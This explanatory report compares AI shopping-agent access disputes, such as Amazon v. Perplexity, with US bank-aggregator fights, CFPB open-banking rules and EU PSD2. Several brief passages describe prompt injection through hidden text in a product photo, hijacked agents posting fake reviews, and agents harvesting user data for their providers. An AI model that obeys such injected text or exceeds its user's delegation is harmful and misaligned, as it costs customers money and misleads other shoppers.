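# Screen Scraping, Data Aggregators and Ticket Bots: Lessons for AI Agent Access

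## What is an access dispute, and who are the parties?

An access dispute is a conflict over who may use a website or account system on someone else's behalf. Banks have had such disputes with budgeting apps, ticket sellers with scalpers who use bots, and web platforms with companies that copy their pages. The newest disputes concern AI agents, which are programs, usually built on a language model, that choose and carry out steps on websites to complete a task for a user.

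A customer with an account at Williams Sonoma, an American kitchenware chain, might ask an AI agent to find last year's saucepan order and buy the same pan again. Williams Sonoma bans AI shoppers. According to KQED's *Too Many Bots in the Kitchen?* (2026), the only agent on its site will be its own, an "AI Sous Chef" named Olive. The company would accept the same order if the customer placed it by hand, but it objects to software placing it.

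Another shop might have let the agent in. In September, Goswami's *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* (2026) reported that Amazon had banned Muse, Meta's assistant, while Shopify, whose software runs many smaller online stores, had welcomed it. Walmart admits agents it has approved, within limits the customer sets, according to International Business Times' *How America's Biggest Retailers Are Handling AI Agents* (2026).

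### The four parties

The customer holds the account and wants to get a task done with little effort, using software they choose. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), who write openly from the consumer's side, argue in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* that agents could give ordinary people the kind of help that mostly the wealthy now get from brokers and personal assistants. The customer also takes on a risk, because an agent can place the wrong order.

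The intermediary is the company or program that uses the site for the customer. In the saucepan case it is the agent provider, the company that makes or runs the agent. In banking it is typically an account aggregator such as Plaid, which collects a customer's financial data from banks and passes it to apps. Intermediaries want to work on as many sites as possible without negotiating with each one. Perplexity, which makes an AI-equipped browser called Comet, claims that an agent inherits its user's permissions, according to Digital Watch's *Perplexity's Comet hits Amazon's policy wall*.

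Some intermediaries are not acting for a customer when they enter the site. A scalper's bot buys tickets for the scalper, and a price-scraping company fills its own database. The saucepan agent's best argument is that it is only doing what an entitled person asked it to do, and these intermediaries cannot make that argument. Much of the comparison between old intermediaries and AI agents depends on this difference.

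The incumbent is the business that runs the site or account system, such as a shop, bank or ticket seller. It wants to know who is using its system and to control what they do there, partly for security and partly for money. Amazon has objected to Comet on both grounds, saying that criminals could hijack the agent and steal customers' data, and that the agent spoils the individualised shopping experience Amazon has spent decades building. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a blog post by a former Mozilla developer who favours user control, points out that this experience includes sponsored listings, which are advertisements that an agent can skip. Amazon also has its own shopping assistant, Rufus. Worries about hijacked accounts and lost advertising can both be genuine, and it is hard to tell from outside how much each contributes to an incumbent's resistance.

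Third parties never agreed to the access but bear its side effects. When bots empty a ticket sale in seconds, fans who queued by hand pay resale prices or stay at home. With AI agents the side effects are less familiar. An attacker who gains control of a shopper's agent could make it post fake reviews that mislead other shoppers. Heavy automated traffic can also slow a site for everyone. Platforms have told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering a single query may generate twenty times the traffic of a human user. That figure is hearsay, and Pattison and colleagues add that most of today's load comes from scrapers gathering training data. Third parties want a fair turn, a working site and some privacy for information about them in other people's accounts. They have no contract with the intermediary, and usually nobody represents them when it negotiates with the incumbent.

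### Four means of access

An intermediary can reach a site in four basic ways, which differ in whose computer contacts the site and how much the incumbent can see. Those two differences determine much of what the parties can argue about later.

The simplest way for an intermediary to get data from an incumbent's site is to read its public pages without logging in. The intermediary's server requests a page, as a browser would, and software picks out the prices or text. This is screen scraping, in which software reads data from pages made for people. The incumbent sees the request's network address and a "user-agent string", a line of text in which the requesting program names itself. The program's maker can write any name there. Nothing in the request identifies a customer, so the incumbent can judge it by little more than the address, the stated name and the pace of the requests. Many sites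 also post a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages that automated programs should leave alone, but compliance is voluntary. Amazon, an incumbent on its own site, acts as an intermediary on other sites through Amzn-User, a program that fetches live web pages to answer questions people ask the Alexa voice assistant. Amazon warns that Amzn-User may not follow every robots.txt instruction, because a user can trigger the request.

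An intermediary gets further into the incumbent's system when a customer shares a username and password (credential sharing). The intermediary's server logs in as the customer and scrapes the account pages. Budgeting apps long worked this way, and US banks and account aggregators fought over the practice for years. According to a briefing from the Kansas City Fed, a regional bank of the US central bank, a bank that receives a correct password from an unfamiliar computer cannot tell whether the party logging in is the accountholder, a company the accountholder authorised, or a fraudster. Neither the bank nor the customer controls how much data leaves the account, and a thief could steal the password from any company that stores it. A customer who changes the password to cut off one service also cuts off every other service that relied on it. Financial firms now face the same practice from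 AI agents. In November 2026 American Express told customers that an agent signing in with their credentials "may no longer be able to connect", according to a reader's submission in Slashdot's *Will AI Bots Ever Catch on for Online Shopping?* (2026).

A third way runs through the customer's own logged-in browser, and Perplexity's Comet is the best-documented example. When the customer logs in, the site gives the browser a cookie, a unique string of characters that the browser sends back on each visit so that the site recognises the customer. The customer then types an instruction to the built-in Assistant. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go and what to click. The browser carries them out. Only the customer's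 computer contacts the shop, and the password never leaves that computer, according to the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the EFF, a digital-rights group, and four other organisations filed in support of Perplexity.

To the incumbent, an agent running in the customer's browser looks like the customer. Its requests come from the customer's home connection, with the customer's cookie, and in Comet's case with a user-agent string that names Google's Chrome browser. The agent needs no help from the shop because it uses the same buttons and forms as a person, and the shop may not notice it. But the customer may not be directing all the traffic that comes from their machine. Educated Guesswork explains that a vendor could send the browser commands unrelated to anything the customer asked for, and the resulting requests would look the same to the site. The post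 does not suggest that Perplexity does this.

The fourth way is an API (application programming interface), a set of rules through which one program requests data or actions from another. Access usually works through an access token, a revocable digital permit. A customer who wants a budgeting app to read one bank account logs in on the bank's own page and approves that request. The bank then issues the app a token, which the app's server presents with each request for data. The app never holds the password. The bank can see which company is asking, for which customer and under what permission, and it can cancel that token without affecting any other access.

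An API does not by itself end password sharing. In the arrangement that the Kansas City Fed describes, individual apps fetch data without holding the customer's credentials, but a small number of aggregators still hold them. Data may also keep flowing after a customer deletes an app from a phone, because deleting it does not necessarily revoke its authorisation. The incumbent builds the API and so decides what it offers. Amazon has an API for its affiliates, the sites that earn a commission by sending it shoppers, but Educated Guesswork notes that the terms forbid apps that "emulate Amazon's own shopping app functionality", so nobody can use it to build a rival storefront. The incumbent sees and controls the most when access runs through an API, and an intermediary that dislikes the terms has a continuing incentive to go back to the browser.

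### How incumbents refuse

Incumbents mostly use three instruments to keep intermediaries out: a contract, a technical filter and, in the United States, an anti-hacking law.

A site's terms of service are the contract its owner sets for users, and they often ban automated access. A user who breaks them risks losing the account or being sued for breach of contract. Some companies now mention agents explicitly in their terms. For example, Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025) define an agent as "any software or service that takes autonomous or semi-autonomous action" for someone else.

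Bot detection software guesses whether a visitor is a person or a program from clues such as the reputation of a network address or requests made faster than a person could make them. It may also present a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for machines. The guesses are sometimes wrong. *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* (Parvez, 2026) lists being mistaken for a scraper as one reason agents are blocked, along with security rules and deliberate bans.

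The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking statute, punishes unauthorized access to a computer. A company can also sue under it if it shows that the defendant intentionally accessed its computers without authorization or beyond what was authorized, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Congress passed the act in 1986 with break-ins in mind, so courts have had to decide who is accessing the computer when a program acts for an invited customer. In Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an appeals court concluded in August 2026 that the customer is.

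### Four issues that disputes mix together

Arguments over access tend to run together four issues that have separate answers.

One question in an access dispute is whether the intermediary may use the service at all. If the customer has given permission but the incumbent has refused, someone has to decide whose answer counts, or whether the intermediary needs permission from both. A delegation is a grant of authority from the customer to act within stated limits. Pattison and colleagues hold that a person entitled to use a service should ordinarily be able to delegate that use to an agent. Amazon, by contrast, reserves the right in its *Conditions of Use* to limit any agent's access at its sole discretion.

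Another issue is who is asking for access. Amazon requires every agent to put its name in the user-agent string, to answer truthfully when asked whether it is a computer, and not to imitate the speed or pattern of human typing. The same terms let Amazon refuse access, so an agent that gives its true name gains no right of entry and becomes easier to block. Its provider then has a reason to hide the name, and the incumbent can cite the hiding as proof that the agent is dangerous. A rule on identification will not end that cycle while the first issue is unresolved.

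The parties may also disagree about who pays when something goes wrong. Suppose a seller hides text in a product photo that makes the agent order the wrong pan, or ten of them. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and no complete defence exists. Amazon's contract makes customers responsible for all activity under their account or password, so the starting point between Amazon and the customer is that the customer bears the loss. Amazon's terms do not settle whether the customer could recover the money from the agent provider. The shop's permission does not settle who pays either, because an approved agent can still order ten pans and one acting without approval may cause no loss.

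The last issue is how the intermediary uses the access. A fan's agent that buys two seats and a scalper's bot that buys two thousand may follow the same steps on the same pages. The difference is the quantity and what happens to the tickets afterwards. In the saucepan case, the agent reads the customer's order history to find the right pan, but its provider could also keep that history, sell it or train a model on it. Pattison and colleagues consider an agent to have gone beyond what the user delegated if it also gathers training data for its provider. The shop would have trouble catching this, because it cannot see what happens to a page once it reaches the provider's servers.

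Banks, ticket sellers and web platforms have each found some answer to part of these four issues (permission, identity, liability for harm, and use), by contract, statute, court ruling or technical standard. Each history can be read by asking which issues were settled and who was left to deal with the rest.

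## How did US banks and account aggregators settle their dispute?

US banks and account aggregators fought for about two decades over aggregators logging in with customers' bank passwords. They then agreed, mostly through private contracts, that aggregators should connect through APIs instead. They still disagree about who should pay for those connections, and federal regulators are reconsidering whether an aggregator counts as the customer's representative.

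The Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data* (2025) cites estimates that at least 100 million consumers had authorised a third party to access their financial data by 2024.

### How a password-based connection works

A customer with a checking account, a credit card and an investment account at three different firms may want one budgeting app to show all three balances. The app's maker could build a connection to each firm, but other customers will use different firms, so it hires an aggregator that has already built connections to most financial firms.

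The app opens a screen supplied by the aggregator, and the customer picks a bank from a list. In the older version, the next screen carried the bank's logo and looked like its home page. The customer typed a username and password there, which went to the aggregator. According to American Banker's *Wells Fargo, PNC tell Trustly to stop screen scraping customer data*, the aggregator then impersonated the customer, logged in to the bank's website and copied the account data for the app.

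Each login gives the app only that day's balance, so the aggregator stores the customer's password and logs in again on its own schedule to keep the figures current, whether or not the customer has opened the app. This continues until the customer changes the password, the bank blocks the login, or the bank redesigns its pages in a way the software can't read.

The customer may have wanted the app to read one balance, but the password also gives it access to the statements, the home address and the other accounts at that bank. American Banker reports that financial-technology companies ("fintechs") sometimes prefer scraping because they want data that a bank's API does not offer, and that scraping can collect almost anything, with or without the customer's permission.

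### What the banks objected to, and the aggregators' reply

Banks complained about the load that aggregators put on their servers. Aggregators refresh the accounts of everyone who has connected an app, even when those customers aren't checking their balances.

They also complained that aggregators made fraud harder to detect, because an aggregator's logins can look like a thief's. A bank must either get used to ignoring a sign of theft or block the logins and break an app that the customer chose. One bank executive told American Banker that newer aggregators "try to obfuscate their traffic" so that it appears to come from a consumer.

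Banks also objected that they could not control what data an aggregator copied, how long it kept the data, or who else received it. And if thieves stole passwords from an aggregator and emptied accounts, customers would ask their bank for the money back. Banks did not want to refund losses caused by another company's poor security, and without a contract with the aggregator, it was unclear whether a bank could recover the money.

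The aggregators replied that customers had asked for the service, and the law gave them some support. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the main US financial privacy statute, generally bars financial institutions from sharing private information with outside companies unless they have told customers and let them opt out. But an institution may share the information if the customer consents or directs it to, and the Congressional Research Service says this exception makes the current system of data sharing possible.

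Aggregators and fintechs also said that banks were using security as a pretext to block competitors. The banks did have money at stake, because they earn fees when customers pay by credit or debit card and much less when an app moves money straight out of a checking account, which account data makes easier. The Congressional Research Service reports that JPMorgan Chase and the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, warned that data sharing could increase such payments, which they said may protect consumers less than cards do. They may well be right about consumer protection, but banks would also lose revenue if customers switched from cards.

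The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks, commissioned consumer surveys on whether customers understood what they were agreeing to. In the one it published in 2019, about 80% of people who used financial apps did not fully realise that the app or a third party might store their bank username and password. The Clearing House had a side in the dispute, and the survey did not measure how many of these people would have refused had they known. But the aggregators' main argument was that customers had agreed, and that argument is weaker if most customers did not know that someone would keep their password.

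### From lawsuits to contracts

In one of the first suits, at the end of 1999, First Union, a large bank based in North Carolina, sued Secure Commerce Services, a company that logged in to customers' accounts for them. The case produced no judgment on whether a customer's permission was enough to allow this access. Other banks made deals instead. JPMorgan Chase's partnership with the aggregator Yodlee goes back two decades, according to InvestmentNews' *JPMorgan and Yodlee update data access pact as new fees loom* (2025).

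In November 2015 the Wall Street Journal reported that large banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo, had disrupted the flow of data to popular personal-finance sites. Customers' budgeting apps stopped updating. The banks cited security and overloaded servers, while the apps' makers accused them of shutting out competitors. Blocking also had a downside for the banks, because it inconvenienced their own customers.

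Some banks and aggregators settled the dispute through contracts. In January 2017 JPMorgan Chase and Intuit, which then owned the budgeting app Mint, agreed that customers could send their Chase data to Intuit's products through an API without sharing their passwords. Wells Fargo signed similar deals around the same time. But each contract required work from lawyers and engineers on both sides, which was hard to repeat for every pair of companies in a country with thousands of banks.

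Banks, aggregators and fintechs addressed part of that problem in October 2018 by launching the Financial Data Exchange (FDX), a non-profit, to write a common standard for these connections. An FDX-style API describes accounts and transactions in the same way at every bank that adopts it, so an aggregator can reuse its software. FDX board member Eyal Sivan told American Banker that such a standard makes connections cheaper to build. The standard does not require banks to offer connections, and it leaves banks and aggregators to agree on the price.

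Some banks still went to court. In 2020 PNC, TD Bank and others sued Plaid, by then one of the largest aggregators, over its look-alike login screens. American Banker quotes TD's claim that Plaid copied the bank's branding to "dupe" customers into thinking they were on the bank's own platform. The legal claim concerned trademarks, logos and colour schemes, so the banks could attack the login screens without asking a court to decide whether customers may hand over their own passwords. The suits could therefore end without an answer to that question. Plaid settled, and eventually signed agreements with these and hundreds of other banks to move from scraping to APIs. Other large aggregators did the same.

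Customers sued Plaid too. In a class action in federal court in California, they alleged that Plaid had obtained their logins through those screens and collected more data than their apps needed. Plaid denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $58 million, delete some of the data it held and limit what it stored. The court approved the settlement in 2022. Customers, rather than banks, won these limits, but only by suing after the fact and only against one company.

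### What the contracts do, and who is still scraping

An API contract deals with most of the banks' original objections, because the access token identifies the company requesting data. Banks had previously struggled to tell an aggregator from a thief. The bank and the aggregator can then negotiate the rest. According to *Open Banking Regulation in 2026* (2026), published on the law firm blog Consumer Finance Monitor, these agreements cover liability, insurance, audits, data security, service levels and the use of trademarks. Truist, a large regional bank, signed one with Plaid in March 2026. American Banker's *On the day of a would-be deadline, open banking is in flux* (2026) reports that the two companies will also share signs of risk from their networks to help prevent fraud.

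It is hard to say how much of this the market would have done by itself. When JPMorgan Chase later signed its paid contracts, its spokesman said "the free market worked", but federal regulators had been working on a data-access rule since 2016. The Congressional Research Service attributes the early adoption of APIs to anticipated regulation as well as customer demand. The banks that signed in those years had reason to think a rule would come anyway.

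The move to APIs is also incomplete. The Congressional Research Service notes that APIs are most common at larger banks, because smaller banks may find them relatively costly to build and maintain. In June 2026, Consumer Finance Monitor described password-based scraping as still "prevalent".

Trustly, a Stockholm company, is an aggregator outside the arrangement. Its "pay by bank" service lets people pay a business directly from a bank account, and the company's clients include Coinbase and Western Union. In October 2025 Wells Fargo sent Trustly two letters demanding that it stop scraping the bank's customer data and using its logo. Wells Fargo and PNC told Trustly to get the data through Akoya, a data network partly owned by large banks that runs API connections for them.

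Trustly took the logo down but kept scraping, and according to American Banker it was still doing so in April 2026. The reason is unclear, since Trustly has its own API and an existing relationship with Akoya, and had called screen scraping a "risky practice" in a letter to regulators. The demand to remove the logo had the stronger legal basis. A company that copies a bank's logo faces a familiar trademark claim, while no court had settled whether the bank could forbid the login. A bank can try to block the traffic instead, but it must first recognise it.

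Akoya wants regulators to ban scraping. It argued in an October 2025 letter that without a ban, banks would have to pay for expensive APIs while their customers remained exposed to the risks of scraping. That is a fair point about incentives, but a ban would also bring Akoya business and remove the only alternative an aggregator has if it dislikes a bank's API terms.

### A federal right to the data

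While the companies negotiated, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) was writing a rule on access to account data. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, requires financial companies to give consumers electronic information about their accounts on request. Congress left the details to the CFPB, then a new agency, which finished its rule in October 2024.

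The rule turned a short provision into a detailed system of data sharing. It applied to banks with at least $850 million in assets and some other financial companies, and covered credit cards and accounts used for everyday electronic payments, such as checking accounts. Companies had to give the customer, or a third party the customer had authorised, 24 months of transactions, the account's terms and some personal details. They also had to share enough information for the third party to start a payment. The largest banks were due to comply by 1 April 2026 and the smallest by 2030.

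Third parties could collect and use data only as far as was reasonably necessary for the product the customer had asked for. A budgeting app, for example, could read transactions to draw up a budget but not to build advertising profiles. An authorisation lasted a year, and third parties also had to meet federal data-security standards.

The rule also barred banks from charging either the customer or the third party for the data. This mattered more to the companies than most of the technical detail, because a bank that had to provide access but could set any price could still keep out anyone it liked.

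The CFPB's rule did not change how liability was divided. According to the Congressional Research Service, existing rules would determine what a bank owed its customer if shared data led to fraud. Critics of the rule complained about this, and the banks' objection was reasonable, since the rule would have required them to share data without establishing who should pay for any resulting fraud.

The Bank Policy Institute, the Kentucky Bankers Association and Forcht Bank, a Kentucky bank, sued on the day the CFPB released the rule. They argued that the CFPB had exceeded the powers Congress gave it, and they objected to the ban on fees. Banks said they were being made to build costly systems for other companies' profit. Fintechs mostly supported the rule.

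In 2025, under the Trump administration, the CFPB reversed its position and told the court that its own rule was unlawful and should be set aside. The Financial Technology Association, a trade group that includes Plaid, had by then won the right to join the case, so the fintech industry was left to defend the rule without the agency.

### JPMorgan names a price

In July 2025, JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, sent aggregators price lists with fees that would total hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan Tells Fintechs to Pay Up for Customer Data Access* (2025). Companies that used the data for payments would pay more.

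The bank defended the fees by citing its costs and the volume of requests, an old complaint about server load. That month CNBC reported on an internal JPMorgan memo. According to the memo, aggregators made 1.89 billion data requests in June 2025, and customers initiated only 13% of them. The rest came from aggregators refreshing data under a permission the customer had given earlier. These figures come from the bank, and they do not show that the other 87% of requests were useless. For example, an app that warns people before their account runs out of money has to check the balance even when they are not using the app.

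Volume does not explain why payments companies should pay more. Sending an account number to a payments company should cost a bank about as much as sending it to a budgeting app. A bank could argue that payments bring a greater risk of fraud. But payments companies also threaten its card revenue, and the Congressional Research Service suggests that banks may be charging the higher fees to limit payments that compete with cards.

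Fintechs and aggregators at first refused to negotiate. Crypto and fintech companies, some with allies close to the White House, complained that the fees could put firms out of business. On 29 July the CFPB dropped its request that the court throw out the rule and asked for a pause to rewrite it. According to *On Reconsideration* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, this change may have been partly a response to the aggregators' campaign against the fees.

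Plaid agreed in September to pay JPMorgan's fees, ending the united front against them. Neither company disclosed the amount. Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan-Plaid Data Fee Deal Shifts Open Banking Battlefield* (2025) reported that another trade group, of which Plaid was a member, had been about to sue JPMorgan over the fees. Dan Quan, a former CFPB official who now invests in fintech, expected little resistance after the deal. "The biggest player has already caved," he said. Plaid said it had no plans to pass the cost on to its clients.

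By November JPMorgan had also signed with Yodlee, Morningstar and Akoya. The MortgagePoint's *JPMorgan Chase, Fintechs Agree on Data Payments* (2025), citing CNBC, reported that the companies under the new contracts made more than 95% of the data requests on the bank's systems. They had reportedly negotiated lower prices than the bank first proposed and won small concessions, according to EMARKETER's *How JPMorgan’s ‘open banking’ fees are playing out*. By April 2026 the bank said its agreements covered all the aggregator traffic on its APIs.

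These percentages measure how much of one bank's traffic comes under paid contracts, not what share of the country's account data has moved from scraping to APIs.

PNC's chief executive, William Demchak, applauded JPMorgan and said PNC was discussing fees of its own. Neither PNC nor Wells Fargo was charging at the time of the Trustly letters. Justin Schardin, an analyst at CFRA Washington Analysis, told Bloomberg Law that if banks were already charging by the time a new rule was ready, the CFPB would find it hard to forbid fees a second time.

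Banks call this a normal commercial outcome, since companies in many industries pay for API access. The American Bankers Association, their main trade group, says that banks bear substantial costs to build and protect the connections. The Financial Technology Association says that the deal shows how the largest banks can set a "new market floor" while the rules are uncertain. Both descriptions fit the known facts, but the prices are secret, so outsiders cannot check whether they are close to the cost of providing the data. If they are much higher, smaller fintechs are likely to be hurt more than Plaid, which can spread a large fee over thousands of clients. Laura Huntley, a consultant at FTI Consulting quoted by Bloomberg Law, warns that excessive charges would raise "a barrier to entry to smaller fintechs".

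### The blocked deadline and the rewrite

In October 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Kentucky (2025) blocked the CFPB from enforcing its open banking rule until the agency finished reconsidering it. The court found that the banks would probably succeed in showing that the rule was arbitrary and exceeded the agency's authority, according to National Law Review's *Federal Court Halts Implementation of CFPB’s Open Banking Rule* (2025). It also accepted that the banks could not recover the money they would spend on compliance, as Cooley's *Court Enjoins CFPB’s Open Banking Rule Pending New Rulemaking* explains. The first compliance deadline, already postponed from 1 April to 30 June 2026, no longer had any force.

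The order is preliminary, so the court has not finally ruled on the rule's legality. The CFPB and the Financial Technology Association appealed. On 30 March 2026 the appeals court put the case on hold while the CFPB worked on a replacement rule.

The rule therefore remains on the books, but the CFPB cannot enforce it. Consumer Finance Monitor notes that the order binds only the CFPB. State attorneys general and state financial regulators might argue that they can enforce the 2024 rule. Nothing suggests that any has tried, and if one did, a bank would surely cite the Kentucky court's reasoning.

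The rewrite of the open-banking rule has been slow. In August 2025 the CFPB published a notice asking for comments on 36 questions. Later that year, short of money, it planned to skip some of the usual steps to issue changes quickly. It returned to the full process after receiving $145 million, Bloomberg Law reported in January 2026 (*CFPB Returns to Full Open-Banking Rewrite After Cash Infusion*). By 5 August 2026 a proposed rule was with the White House for review (Berry, 2026, *What we know about the CFPB's forthcoming open-banking rule*).

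In October 2026, Bloom Credit's *Where Section 1033 Actually Stands* (2026), a guide from a company that sells data services to banks, listed the proposal as still under review. The usual 90 days for such a review ran out in early November, though the White House can take longer. As of early December, there was no report that the proposal had been published.

The likely compromise on price has leaked. Consumer Finance Monitor reported in June that the CFPB intended to drop the ban on fees and let banks charge after they had answered a certain number of requests for free. That would protect an app that checks an account occasionally, but allow charges for the constant refreshing that JPMorgan complained about. A lot depends on where the free allowance ends and whether the price after that is capped, and nobody outside the government has seen either detail. Without a cap, a bank could still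 make frequent access too expensive for a competitor.

Lawmakers could change the outcome too. Two bills introduced in New York in March 2026 would ban fees and extend coverage to small-business accounts, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Both were still in committee in October. In Congress, the proposed GUARD Financial Data Act would protect scraping, which the banks want to end. Aggregators would have to explain the risks of scraping and let customers opt out, but banks could not refuse access to the data of customers who did not. A law like this would let aggregators return to scraping as an alternative to APIs, which would give them some bargaining power over fees. The agreement on APIs is an industry practice that neither the courts nor Congress has made into law.

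### Who counts as the customer's representative?

The fight over fees has drawn most of the attention, but it could matter more whether the legal definition of a consumer covers a data company with millions of users. The Dodd-Frank Act defines a consumer as an individual or "an agent, trustee, or representative acting on behalf of an individual". Congress wrote that definition before anyone had to decide whether it covered such companies.

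On a broad reading, an aggregator becomes the customer's representative when the customer authorises it. The 2024 rule took roughly this approach, letting commercial third parties receive the data once the customer had authorised them and they had accepted the limits on using it. On a narrow reading, a representative is someone who owes the customer a duty of loyalty, such as a guardian or a trustee. A budgeting app owes no such duty and may sell the customer other products, and an aggregator works for the app.

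Both readings have merit. The narrow one interprets the term by the words listed with it, including "trustee", and a trustee must put the beneficiary's interests first. It also fits the Plaid class action, in which customers complained about a company that was supposed to be acting for them. But it would make the right much less useful, because people want their data mainly so that another service can use it, and few will download two years of transactions and transfer them by hand.

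The CFPB's August 2025 notice, *Personal Financial Data Rights Reconsideration*, reopened questions about fees, security and privacy. It also reopened the question of whether third parties can represent consumers in getting their data at all, according to American Banker's *CFPB revamps 1033 open banking rule with new focus on fees*.

The value of these contracts to the aggregators depends on whether Section 1033 covers aggregators. If it does, a bank that offers bad terms must take into account the customer's legal right to get the data through an aggregator. If it does not, customers can still request the data themselves, but the aggregator has only its contract, and the bank can raise the price or decline to renew. The same question would apply to an AI agent that collects a customer's bank statements, because its provider is also a company acting on the customer's instructions.

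## What changed in Europe when access became a legal right?

In 2015 the European Union answered whether a company may collect a customer's bank data on that customer's behalf, a question US regulators have reopened. Its second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) gave bank customers a right to use such companies and required the companies to hold a licence. National governments had until 13 January 2018 to write the directive into their own law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2015/2366*. The UK did so while it was still a member state and kept the rules after it left the EU.

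### The bargain in PSD2

PSD2, formally the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2015/2366* (2015), covers two services. An account information service reads a customer's accounts, as Plaid does in the US, and a payment initiation service starts a payment directly from the account, as Trustly does. Under Article 67, customers may use an account information service with any payment account they can reach online. The bank must treat requests made through the service "without any discrimination for other than objective reasons".

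The bank also may not make access depend on a contract with the intermediary. Without a contract, the bank has nowhere to set a price. According to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the compromise text of a law that will replace much of PSD2, this made charging for the data "in practice not possible".

In return, the intermediary must have a licence or registration from a national regulator and the customer's explicit consent. It must identify itself to the bank in every session, and it may read only the accounts the customer has chosen. It may use the data only for the service the customer asked for, so a budgeting service cannot sell transaction histories to a lender.

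A European bank has to accept any company that a regulator has licensed, including companies it sees as competitors, while a US bank decides which aggregators it trusts and writes its conditions into each contract.

### One account check, step by step

The technical rules came later, in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018). Most of them applied from 14 September 2019, according to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow (2018), so for about 20 months customers had the right without the full rules on how to exercise it.

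Suppose a customer wants a budgeting app to show their current account balance. The app's maker either holds a licence or buys the connection from an aggregator that does. The aggregator's server contacts the bank's interface and presents a qualified certificate, a digital document signed by a supervised issuer. The certificate contains the company's licence number, the name of the regulator that registered it, and the role it may play, such as reading accounts or starting payments. The bank can check the signature, so it knows which company is calling even if the two have never dealt with each other, which it could not reliably learn from a user-agent string.

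The aggregator then asks the bank to start a login. In the most common design, the app sends the customer to the bank's own page or app. The customer logs in there with two independent proofs of identity, such as a password and a code sent to a registered phone. The EU calls this strong customer authentication. The bank's interface then typically issues an access token that lets the aggregator read the balance.

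The bank knows from the login that its own customer is present. It may not also check for itself what permission the customer gave the intermediary, because the regulation lists such checks among the possible obstacles to access. If the intermediary misstates what the customer agreed to, the intermediary's regulator has to deal with it.

The app will also need to refresh the balance when the customer isn't using it. Article 36 of the regulation allows an intermediary to do this no more than four times in 24 hours, unless the bank agrees to more and the customer consents. The limit doesn't apply when the customer actively requests the information. JPMorgan complained about this same kind of traffic from aggregators and set a price for it.

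The permission also expires. Under the original rules, customers had to log in at the bank again every 90 days, or the data stopped. Intermediaries complained that their apps lost users because people forgot or gave up. Since July 2023 the interval in the EU has been 180 days. The UK dropped the repeat login at the bank and instead requires the intermediary to ask the customer every 90 days whether to continue.

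### The argument over scraping

The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that drafted the technical rules, wanted to end scraping by unidentified companies. Its February 2017 draft would have let a bank that built an API require every intermediary to use it. Banks largely supported this. Fintech companies that relied on scraping objected that a bank could meet the rule with a slow or unreliable API, leaving them no other way to access accounts.

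In May 2017 the European Commission, which had the final say on the text, proposed letting intermediaries go back to the customer website if the API failed. The EBA objected that this fallback would add costs and hold back the development of APIs. The Commission kept the fallback but allowed regulators to exempt banks with good APIs.

The European Commission's final text let a bank either admit intermediaries through its ordinary customer website, provided they could identify themselves, or build a "dedicated interface", in practice an API. The dedicated interface had to be as available and as fast as the bank's own website. If five requests in a row went unanswered for 30 seconds each, an intermediary could presume the interface was down and use the customer website until the bank fixed it.

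An intermediary using the fallback is still scraping, but it must identify itself, log the data it takes and, if its regulator asks, justify using the fallback.

To win an exemption, a bank had to show that intermediaries had tested its interface to their satisfaction and used it widely for at least three months, and that the bank fixed problems quickly. If the interface fell short for more than two weeks, the regulator had to withdraw the exemption, and the bank then had at most two months to set up the fallback. This was a clever incentive, since a bank could keep scrapers off its website only by offering them an interface that worked. Its weakness was that each country left its own regulator to judge whether the interface worked.

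### Obstacles and uneven supervision

The technical rules prohibited "obstacles" without settling what counted as one, listing only practices that "may" qualify, such as forcing customers to log in through the bank's own page. Banks considered that page the safest place to log in, while many intermediaries thought it made customers give up partway through. The EBA issued an opinion in June 2020 to clarify which practices were unlawful, and in 2021 it pressed national regulators to act against banks that had not removed the obstacles.

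Neither step ended the dispute. The Council of the European Union's text says that intermediaries still face "many unjustified obstacles" and that the market and its supervisors remain unsure what the ban covers. Its list of forbidden practices, which draws on the EBA's work, indicates what the complaints are. Banks may not make customers type in their account number by hand, demand two logins for a single payment, or add steps that they do not require when the customer uses the bank directly. Each may look minor, but a customer who can pay by card with one tap has little patience for a second login.

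Supervision varied from country to country. Payment Expert (2026) summarises the Commission's review of PSD2, which found that open banking was inefficient and that national supervisors had inconsistent powers. No EU-wide authority enforces the access rules, and a company could get its licence in a country with a lenient regulator. Strong customer authentication was delayed repeatedly and came fully into force only in 2021.

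The EU also does not know how many people use the right it created. The Council of the European Union's text refers to a data gap that prevents "any effective measurement" of take-up, and it would require the EBA to report on the market every two years.

### What happened in the UK

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) added its own requirements to PSD2's. It concluded in 2016 that the large banks did not have to compete hard enough for customers. It then ordered the nine biggest banks and building societies, now known as the CMA9, to build APIs to one common standard and to pay for the body that would write it, now called Open Banking Limited. PSD2 alone let each bank choose among several API standards, so an aggregator in continental Europe had more versions to support.

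Open banking in the UK reached 5 million users in January 2022 (FF News, *Open Banking passes the 5 million users milestone*, 2022). Open Banking Limited (2025) counted 15.16 million in July 2025, which it described as nearly one in three adults. By December the number had passed 16 million (Payment Expert, *UK Open banking hits 16 million users with VRPs around the corner*, 2025).

These figures overstate how many people use open banking. Open Banking Limited's *Open Banking in 2025* (2026) explains that the organisation cannot tell when one person uses two services, so it counts connections to each brand. A person with a budgeting app and a tax app may appear twice. The Payments Association's *The state of open banking payments in the UK in 2026* makes the same point and calls the growth steady.

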